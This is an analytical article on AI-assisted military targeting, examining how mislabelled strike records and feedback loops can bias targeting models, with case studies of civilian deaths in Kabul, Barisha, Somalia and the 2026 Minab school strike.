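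Ukrainian officials say that an operator always makes the final decision to attack. But the ministry's list of common uses for models trained on its dataset includes a system that enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Andreasen says systems that search, select and attack without help remain uncommon. If nobody reviews what such a drone detects, whoever chooses the area before take-off has to assume that any truck there belongs to the enemy.

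## What do wrongful kills in the training data do to a model?

No public document shows a military training a targeting model on the results of its own strikes, so the effects can only be inferred. Most of the relevant theory comes from civilian research on policing, lending and medicine. It suggests that the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. A model can still be accurate after training on many scattered errors, but it tends to reproduce an error that analysts make repeatedly about the same kind of person.

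### Random errors

Suppose a careless clerk mislabels people regardless of who they are. He labels a share *a* of non-targets "enemy" and a share *b* of real targets "not enemy". Among people with the same features, such as similar travel and call patterns, the share labelled "enemy" is then

recorded probability = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true probability.

If *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, people with no chance of being a target get a recorded probability of 20 per cent, and people with a 90 per cent chance get 83 per cent. These probabilities are wrong, but they still rank people correctly as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1 the labels contain no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a general version in which the error rates can differ from case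 to case.

With enough data, a model trained on the clerk's labels would therefore put the same people at the top of its list. It would need more examples, because the gap between people who are certainly targets and people who are certainly not has shrunk from 100 points to 70. Thresholds also shift, so officers who flag everyone with a score above 50 per cent would be flagging people whose true chance of being a target is as low as 43 per cent. If *a* were 40 per cent and *b* zero, the same threshold would include people whose true chance is as low as 17 per cent.

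Menon and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect two methods of classifying images of handwritten sixes and sevens. They flipped 30 per cent of the training labels, with more errors among the digits that were hardest to tell apart. Both methods were still about 95 per cent accurate on a correctly labelled test set.

The ranking can stay correct when errors are concentrated in borderline cases like these, but it may be wrong when errors depend on the case in other ways. Suppose 40 per cent of the men who visit a camp are fighters, and analysts label all the visitors correctly. Only 10 per cent of the lorry drivers on a border road are fighters, but analysts label half of the innocent drivers "enemy", along with all the fighters. The recorded share of enemies is then 40 per cent for the camp visitors and 55 per cent for the drivers. A model trained on these labels would rank the drivers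 as more suspicious, even though *a* + *b* is well below 1 in both groups.

### Errors that follow the strikes

Strike records are likely to contain this second kind of error because they cover only the people whom the force chose to attack. If a developer treats everyone else as innocent, then for a person with features *x*,

P(recorded enemy | *x*) = P(struck | *x*) × P(recorded enemy | struck, *x*).

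The first factor is the chance that the force struck such a person, and the second is the chance that it then recorded him as an enemy. If the force records nearly all the dead as enemies killed in action (EKIA), as a source alleged it did in Operation Haymaker, the second factor is close to 1 for everyone, and the model learns whom the force struck in the past.

Two hypothetical valleys each have 10,000 men, 100 of them fighters. A military force flies most of its drones over the first valley. It kills 200 men there and 20 in the second, and records all of them as enemies. A model trained on these records would rate a man from the first valley ten times as likely to be an enemy, although both valleys have the same share of fighters.

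Giving the model more information could make this worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) discusses a similar problem with arrests, which depend on both a person's behaviour and their neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with crime but affects who gets arrested, adding it to a model trained on arrests makes the model worse at predicting crime. Giving the targeting model data on which valley a man lives in would have the same effect.

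Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they become visible only after a particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can learn whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a detained one would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is harder when the decision-maker knew something missing from the data. If officers chose targets from informants' tips but the developer has only phone records, the model may attribute to phone habits what the officers learned from the tips.

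Treating everyone who has no label as innocent is also risky. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this the "most naive" assumption in the field, though it was reasonable for SKYNET because the couriers it looked for were so rare. The assumption does not distort a model's ranking of people if everyone labelled as a target really is one and those labelled are a fair sample of all targets. The same conditions applied to Lavender's list of suspects. Strike records can fail both, because they may include wrongful kills and cover only the fighters the force managed to find.

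However, biased selection doesn't always produce a biased model. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) consider police who search pedestrians for contraband and honestly record what they find. If the police search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds than white ones, more of those searches find nothing. A model trained only on the search results predicts less contraband on Black pedestrians, so it partly reverses the officers' bias.

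But the model can inherit the bias if the developer trains it to predict the decision to search, or assumes that everyone the police didn't search was carrying nothing. Strike records could easily have both problems. When nearly every strike counts as a hit, the label is almost the same as the decision to strike, and the developer may assume that everyone who wasn't struck is innocent.

By the same reasoning, if a force recorded its wrongful kills accurately and trained a model only on people it had struck, the model could learn to be less suspicious of the groups the force had been too quick to attack.

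### Two hundred recorded hits

Suppose a force has records of 200 confirmed hits on individuals, but 60 of the dead were civilians. It trains a model on these records and uses it to pick 100 more people. If the model reproduces the mix in its training data, 30 of the 100 are civilians. The force kills all 100 and later admits that three of the deaths were errors.

| | According to the records | In reality |
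|---|---|---|
| Enemies among the first 200 dead | 200 | 140 |
| Enemies among the next 100 dead | 97 | 70 |
| Precision of the model | 97% | 70% |
| Enemies among the 297 people now labelled "enemy" | 297 | 210 |

The new data set has 87 wrong labels in 297, or 29 per cent, down from 30 per cent. The share falls very slowly because the force admits few of its errors. If the force continued in the same way for ten rounds of 100 strikes, it would kill about 280 civilians, and 27 per cent of its "enemy" labels would still be wrong. If it had admitted 27 of the 30 errors in the first round, the share would have fallen to 23 per cent at once.

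An average error rate can hide all this. If 100,000 civilians live in the area, the original 60 wrong labels affect only 0.06 per cent of them, and random errors at that rate would do almost no harm. But these 60 people resembled fighters closely enough for the force to kill them, so the wrong labels are concentrated among the people it is most important to classify correctly.

The recorded precision of 97 per cent would also reassure anyone who tested the model against the force's own records. Cook and Klawa, who have worked on labelling for US defence and intelligence agencies, ran a similar test in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (2025). They added systematic errors to a training set and to the validation set used to check the models. The models appeared to perform well even when up to 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, because repeating an error counted as a correct answer.

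Smaller errors can matter too. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied tools that predict reoffending but are trained and tested on arrests. They found that even a small bias in who gets arrested could cast doubt on a conclusion about whether such a tool treats racial groups fairly.

### When would the error grow?

In the example, the error stays near 30 per cent because the model picks civilians as often as they appear in its training data. A model that always chooses the most likely answer may pick them at a different rate. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If developers add those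 labels to the training data, the next model trains on an even larger share of photographs labelled "nurse". A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" would keep the share stable.

Targeting software that lists the people with the highest scores resembles the first model. Suppose most of the 60 dead civilians were lorry drivers with nearly identical routines, while the 140 fighters had varied routines. The drivers would then form the clearest pattern in the data, and far more than 30 of the next 100 people the software lists could be civilians.

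Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. If training adds at most *δ* to the bias in its data, then

total added bias ≤ *δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the total is at most twice *δ*. If the model labels nine examples for each one a person labels, the limit rises to ten times *δ*. So a regular supply of fresh human labels keeps the loop stable. But the formula measures drift from the original human labels, so it does not count errors in those labels. If analysts wrongly label civilians as enemies 30 per cent of the time, the loop can be stable while the error rate stays at 30 per cent.

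The people being watched may also change. Some fighters die, and others who learn how the force finds them can change phones or hide, while civilians have less reason to think they are targets. If the number of high-scoring fighters halves and the number of high-scoring civilians stays the same, precision in the example falls from 70 to 54 per cent. Precision would probably fall further if commanders lowered the threshold to get more targets.

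Analysts who see a dead man's high score before deciding how to record him may be less willing to admit an error. If the model treats contact with a known enemy as suspicious, each victim wrongly recorded as an enemy raises the scores of his relatives and friends. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes earlier research on a healthcare prediction system that got worse over time because of its own past errors.

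### An urn model of police patrols

The best-known analysis of such a loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Balls in an urn represent past crime records, red for A and black for B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the neighbourhood that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

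When the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all in B. If the chance of finding a crime is even slightly higher in B, at 11 per cent compared with 10 per cent in A, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100 per cent. A split in proportion to crime would send only 52 per cent there.

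Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The correct split of patrols between the two neighbourhoods with the most past incidents was 57 to 43, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first. Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because they are recorded wherever officers are patrolling. If the department gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the first neighbourhood, slightly above the correct share.

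Ensign and colleagues propose to correct the remaining error by discarding records in proportion to visits. If the officer spends 90 per cent of his days in A and 10 per cent in B, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes he discovers in A and 10 per cent of those he discovers in B. In simulations, this brought the urn to roughly the correct split. It also worked for PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the results were noisy. They assume that recorded incidents track the true crime rate, and warn that the method might not work otherwise.

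That assumption does not hold for strikes. An officer who finds no crime adds no ball, so the urn's contents partly reflect where crime happens. A force that records every strike as a hit adds a ball every time, so every district appears to have a 100 per cent success rate. The long-run split of strikes between districts then depends on the first few records and luck, not on where the fighters are.

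Discarding records would not help, because it corrects for how often the force attacked each district but not for what it recorded afterwards. If 90 per cent of the people killed in one district were fighters and 10 per cent in another, the corrected data would still show a success rate of 100 per cent in both.

The correction also requires occasional visits to both neighbourhoods. A police department can send a patrol to a quiet street to improve its data, but a military force cannot lawfully kill people at random for that purpose. A strike also permanently changes the population the model is supposed to describe, whereas an officer can return to the same street and get a different result.

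### Later research on feedback

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. The simulations covered 300 days in Baltimore. Both methods developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some simulations the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what an earlier study found in Oakland.

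These results suggest that software is not necessarily worse than the practice it replaces, and that feedback does not always harm the group one expects. They also suggest that a short trial could make a targeting model look better than it would be after years of retraining.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study models whose decisions determine which outcomes their developers see. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. They prove that retraining only on the observed cases can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if the world never changes. In their example, the model never selects a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, so the developers learn nothing about that group and each retraining fits the model only to the remaining tenth.

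The proof assumes that the labels developers do see are correct. A targeting model's training data could lack labels for the people the force spared and have wrong labels for many of those it killed.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some training methods are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for radar, where even experts may struggle to tell a weak echo from the waves around it. The paper covers three kinds of labelling error, in which the error rate is the same for every sample, varies with the sample (weak echoes are harder to label), or depends on the true class, as when annotators often mistake small boats for buoys.

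The method changes only the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the usual penalty is −log *p* and the new one is 1 − *p*. When the model gives a wrong label a probability of 1 per cent, the usual penalty is 4.6 and the new one is 0.99, so one bad label has less influence.

The new penalty has another useful property. With two classes, the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to 1. Suppose annotators flip a share *φ* of the labels at random, and let *L* be the model's average penalty on the correct labels. Its average penalty on the recorded labels is

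(1 − *φ*)*L* + *φ*(1 − *L*) = *φ* + (1 − 2*φ*)*L*.

As long as *φ* is below one half, the model with the lowest penalty on the recorded labels also has the lowest penalty on the correct labels.

Zang and colleagues tested this on real radar data, including echoes from a steel buoy at sea. They flipped training labels and kept the test labels correct. With two classes and a constant error rate, detection stayed fairly stable until the rate approached 50 per cent, as the theory predicts. When error rates vary, the guarantee holds only if they stay below 50 per cent for every sample or every class. It also requires a model that can fit the correct labels perfectly.

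The 200-hit example is far from meeting the first condition, because the force recorded 27 of the 30 civilians in the second round as enemies, an error rate of 90 per cent. The perfect-fit condition is also doubtful, because a fighter and a civilian can have identical phone records.

In principle, a ranking of people by risk could survive even a 90 per cent error rate. If the force admitted a random tenth of its wrongful kills and never mislabelled a fighter, *a* + *b* would be 0.9, which is still below 1. But admissions are unlikely to be random, because a force is more likely to discover an error if someone investigates the strike.

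Other methods remove labels that are hard for a model to fit. They rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn correct labels before memorising wrong ones. That makes sense for scattered errors, but if analysts always make the same mistake about lorry drivers, the model can learn the mistake as easily as a correct pattern. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) makes a related criticism of methods for collecting labels, many of which assume that noise is random and so don't account for biases that annotators share.

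### New labels and outside evidence

A force could instead ask people to review its old records. In the example, if reviewers found half of the 60 wrongly recorded civilians and made no new mistakes, 30 of the remaining 170 "enemy" labels, or 18 per cent, would still be wrong.

Adding reviewers helps only if their errors are independent. If three reviewers each misjudge 20 per cent of cases independently, the majority is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If all three rely on the same mistaken intelligence report, the majority is wrong too.

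Medicine has a similar problem when treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever observe a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates neurological patients whose outcomes are certain from those whose outcomes are uncertain, and uses experts' guesses to evaluate predictions for the second group. A developer of a targeting model could likewise keep reviewers' guesses about who the dead were separate from verified identities. The guesses would be useful only if the reviewers knew something that the original analysts did not.

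Evidence from outside the strike process is better still, because it can contradict the force's own account. It might come from visits to strike sites, captured membership lists or interviews with relatives. Raids could also provide labels, since investigators can question a captured man and correct a mistake about him. But the people in this evidence need to resemble the people the model will score, and men soldiers can reach may differ from men in remote valleys.

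Outside reports can be skewed too. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues review, researchers used victims' crime reports instead of arrest data to predict hotspots. The software still predicted too few in some districts because people there reported fewer crimes. Reports of civilian deaths probably have similar gaps in places without phone coverage or journalists.

When labels are missing, developers can still set limits on the chance that each one is positive. Valdrighi and colleagues use the lowest and highest plausible chance to give each person without a label a worst-case penalty. In a simulation of lending, this came close to the results of training with every label. The limits have to come from outside knowledge, and they are of little help if they are too wide.

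Missing outcomes also mean that developers can measure a model's risk only as a range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to calculate this range and decide which further outcomes would narrow it most for a given cost. In a simple case, outside evidence might show that 80 of 200 people recorded as enemies were fighters and 20 were civilians, with nothing known about the other 100. A developer who ignored the unknown cases would report a precision of 80 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.

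## Why are civilians misidentified, and has AI made it rarer?

When a strike kills people near a target, the military calls it collateral damage. In a misidentification, the attackers aim at civilians they have mistaken for fighters, or at a civilian building they have mistaken for a military one. The casualty estimate made before a strike offers little protection against this, because staff predict how many civilians near the target will die and assume the target has been correctly identified.

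A force that mistakes civilians for combatants usually records them as combatants, so software that reduced these mistakes would save lives and make the data more accurate.

### Why identifications fail

A crew watching drone video often sees little more than outlines. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a 90-centimetre rifle seen from above is nine pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A shovel handle or pipe of the same length looks much the same, and dust, shade and trees make the objects even harder to tell apart.

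Crews may also miss civilians because they don't watch for long enough. If a family goes out into its yard at random times, once every two hours on average, a crew that watches for ten minutes has a 92 per cent chance of seeing nobody. After eight hours the chance is about 2 per cent. Lewis and Vavrichek point out that drones can stay over a place for longer than crewed aircraft, which gives them an advantage. But even a crew that watches for a long time may not see people who stay indoors, like the two hostages killed in 2015.

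An analyst who targets a suspect through his phone has to be right that he is a militant, that the number belongs to him and that he is carrying the handset today. If each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is only 73 per cent. The third can quickly become false, for example if the suspect lends his phone to his brother.

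Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. Once analysts suspect a driver, almost anything he does can add to the suspicion. If he stops at a house, they may think he is meeting accomplices, and if he drives past it, they may think he is being careful.

Entries in a target database can also go out of date before anyone plans a strike, because armies hand over buildings and civilians move in. If 3 per cent of the sites on a list change use each year, about 26 per cent of the entries that nobody has rechecked for ten years will be wrong.

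### Kabul, 29 August 2021

These causes can combine without AI. In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, later said that those reports repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla.

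That morning, Americans watching a compound they linked to the Afghan branch of ISIS saw a white Corolla there and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid group based in California.

| What they saw | How they interpreted it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the compound | The car in the intelligence reports | A very common car, at the home of Ahmadi's boss |
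| A man with a bag | Possible explosives | A laptop bag |
| Stops around the city | An attacker's preparations | Ahmadi's commute and errands |
| Men loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water for his household |
| The car in a courtyard near the airport | A bomb close to its target | Ahmadi's home |

Each interpretation was possible, and together they seemed convincing. Suppose the odds that the driver was an attacker started at 1 to 100, and the analysts treated each of the five signs as three times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. Multiplying the odds by three five times gives 243 to 100, a 71 per cent chance. If each sign was really only 1.1 times as likely for an attacker, the odds would have risen only to 1.6 to 100.

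The multiplication is also valid only if the signs were independent, and they weren't. The containers looked like explosives mainly because the analysts already suspected the car. Eight hours of surveillance should have reduced mistakes, but it gave the analysts more ordinary behaviour to misread.

The missile killed Ahmadi and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Central Command first said that a large secondary explosion showed the car had been carrying explosives. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike" and said that at least one of the dead was an ISIS facilitator. For more than two weeks, officials described the strike as a confirmed hit.

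Reporters from *The New York Times* retraced Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews, and found that he had been doing routine aid work. On 17 September McKenzie acknowledged that the strike had been a mistake and that the dead were civilians. He said a propane tank might explain the second explosion.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and blamed errors in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but that only someone looking for a child would have noticed.

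Kabul had many journalists, and Ahmadi worked for an American charity that could vouch for him. Few people in a remote valley have reporters nearby or an employer like that.

### The case for AI

Larry Lewis, who has studied American civilian-casualty incidents for the research organisation CNA, concluded that misidentification caused roughly half of those in Afghanistan. The share was 4 per cent in the military's own files for Iraq and Syria, and Khan found 17 per cent at the sites she visited. The wars and methods differ, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. But if Lewis is right, measures that only limit the blast around a target don't address about half of such incidents.

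He also found, in data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of mission, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that watching for a long time through a good camera is enough to identify civilians. It is also consistent with Lewis and Vavrichek's doubts about official descriptions of drones as inherently "surgical".

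Lewis nevertheless thinks AI could help. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski proposed software that would warn a crew when civilians enter the area, or when the scene no longer matches the one used for the casualty estimate. It could also detect when a crew has lost track of one vehicle and started following another, and recognise protective symbols such as a red cross on a roof.

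These uses are sensible because a program can search every frame for children without getting tired or being influenced by assumptions about the driver. In Kabul, it might have detected the child two minutes before launch, and the crew could have waited. A false alarm from such a tool usually does little harm because it only delays a strike, while one from a program that looks for enemies can get someone killed. But crews may learn to ignore a tool that raises too many alarms.

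The same program would have helped much less with the other mistakes in Kabul. It could have correctly labeled an object "container" without detecting the water inside. To clear Ahmadi, someone needed to find out who he was and where he worked, and the video didn't show that.

Lewis's argument is therefore strongest for software designed to look for reasons not to strike, but militaries have mostly bought software that finds targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries currently use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

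### Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the available surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

Three men were inside. The only survivor, a father of five named Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers driving home after a day at an olive press. Helicopters opened fire when the men were about 300 metres from the raid. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed.

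The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, so the men's status remains disputed.

If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was judging it to be a threat, a decision the commander had to make quickly, at night, during a dangerous raid. Without Maven, the Americans might not have noticed the three men. Detecting more of the vehicles in an area doesn't necessarily protect civilians, because many of the additional ones may be theirs.

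Early Maven wasn't always good at detection either. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, cites Katrina Manson's book on Maven as finding that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. It isn't clear whether "accurate" refers to missed objects, false alarms or both, or whether the figures apply to Somalia or Barisha.

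### Somalia before and after Maven

A single raid cannot establish whether AI makes misidentification more or less common. Somalia offers a rough comparison, because the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017 and Airwars has records of alleged American strikes on both sides of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
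|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths rose by a factor of about 3.2, mostly because there were more strikes. The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3.

The change in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

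The bigger problem is that other things changed too. Shortly before Maven arrived, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration relaxed the near-certainty standard for strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The military also began using private contractors more.

Looser rules would probably cause more strikes, and more harm per strike, even without new software. Because the rules and the technology changed at almost the same time, the figures don't show how much each contributed. Maven may have reduced harm while the looser rules increased it by more. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

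The counts also have weaknesses. By February 2020, Airwars listed 204 American attacks in Somalia that the military had acknowledged, and 280 including unconfirmed ones, according to The Intercept (2020), so another force may have carried out some of the alleged strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* attributes 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 to incidents that the military has confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting "fair". The table has at least 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes some claims with weaker sourcing.

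Airwars also notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information. If the two groups searched local reports differently, that could explain part of the change.

The figures also omit strikes that were called off. If a commander cancelled an attack because Maven revealed a child, Airwars had nothing to record. That benefit would appear in the figures only as a lower rate of harm, and the rate did not fall.

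The totals don't show whether AI contributed to a particular death. In 2018, a US drone strike in Somalia killed a woman, Luul, and a child, Mariam, as they travelled by truck to visit relatives. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation, which acknowledged both deaths but found that staff had followed standard procedures. It isn't publicly known whether Maven played any part in the strike, but both deaths count towards the total for the later period either way.

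Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but it does not prove that AI caused the deaths. In reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, a Palantir spokesperson said the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no figures from the company to support this.

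### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials and reporters have traced the data behind the strike in unusual detail. Although this was not a drone strike and no crew misread a video, the same kind of record could send a drone to the wrong building.

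The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. AP reports that after bombs began falling on Tehran, teachers called parents to ask them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 staff and five parents. It puts the death toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

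The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The changes were easy to see from above. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building were gone and that the building had three new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

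When the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed its target data to Central Command, its "target coding" still marked the school building as military, according to people briefed on the early findings. So the school itself was on the target list, and was not hit by a missile meant for the naval base next door.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is inside the base | Military |
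| 2013–2016 | A wall and separate entrances appear | Still military |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool |
| December 2025 | Satellite images show people playing in the yard | Still military in the main database |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Military |

### A correction in the wrong system

The analyst's note is the most important entry in the table. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the database. A US official told AP that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

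The Minab error differed from those in Kabul, where nobody had correctly identified the target before the strike. The American government had held the correct information about the Minab target for about seven years, but in a place where the target developers did not look. More analysts or sharper images would not have helped much unless someone also connected the two systems. The military's no-strike list might have been another safeguard, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told AP that Pentagon staff knew it was out of date.

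CNN reported in July that the target-development platform did give a general warning, with repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources believed this contributed directly to the strike.

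*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives more details of the CNN report. The older MIDB database and its newer counterpart, MARS, both indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for those that posed the most direct threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began, some by a decade.

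That order made military sense, because a launcher can move within hours. But it left the oldest records of fixed sites until last, and those were the most likely to be out of date. A commander could have postponed strikes on such sites until someone had checked the records, since the naval base would still have been there a day later.

Bryant called the attack a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" (The Intercept, 2026). He said relying on outdated imagery was common, but that an image from an intelligence agency is only the start of the work on a target.

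### What did Maven have to do with it?

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

O'Connor reports that, with its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds. If comparing one target with recent images took an hour, checking 1,000 would take 125 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work, but the American military could do it if it started early enough.

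It apparently did not leave itself the time. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises its finding of a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

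In the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which relays more of Bloomberg's account, Erfan (2026) says the order for a large assault came only in the last days of February. Maven reduced the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either, after deep cuts to the teams that did this work.

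If this account is right, the software contributed partly because people wrongly believed that it checked the age of its sources, which gave analysts less reason to check for themselves. Once the old label was in a list of targets, it also looked no different from a new one, although the underlying databases contained warnings that analysts could have acted on if they had taken the time.

Whether an algorithm chose the school is much less clear. The Decoder says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early claims, a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role, and points to old data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The wrong label was years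 older than the war, so a planner without AI could have selected the school from the same database.

AI may still have made the error more likely to have consequences. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a database wrongly describe a civilian building as military. On average, a force that strikes 50 entries a day without checking will hit one such building every two days, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten a day. The data and the share of mistaken strikes are the same in both cases, but the second force has less time to discover one mistake before making the next.

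### Palantir's reply

According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a point, because it did not write the label or tell commanders to bypass the warnings. Former officials quoted by O'Connor likewise said that the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

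After the strike, however, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They check for facts that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Some of the staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did something similar. Lewis had this kind of tool in mind, since its purpose is to find reasons not to strike.

Whether the new function would have saved the school depends on what data it can reach. If it compares a target's label with recent satellite images, the sports field and painted walls might have led it to flag the target. If it reads only the files already attached to the target, it would have found an old label that matched old pictures. The analyst's note would have helped only if somebody had connected the separate tool to Maven. Commanders who had bypassed the existing alerts could also have bypassed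 a new one.

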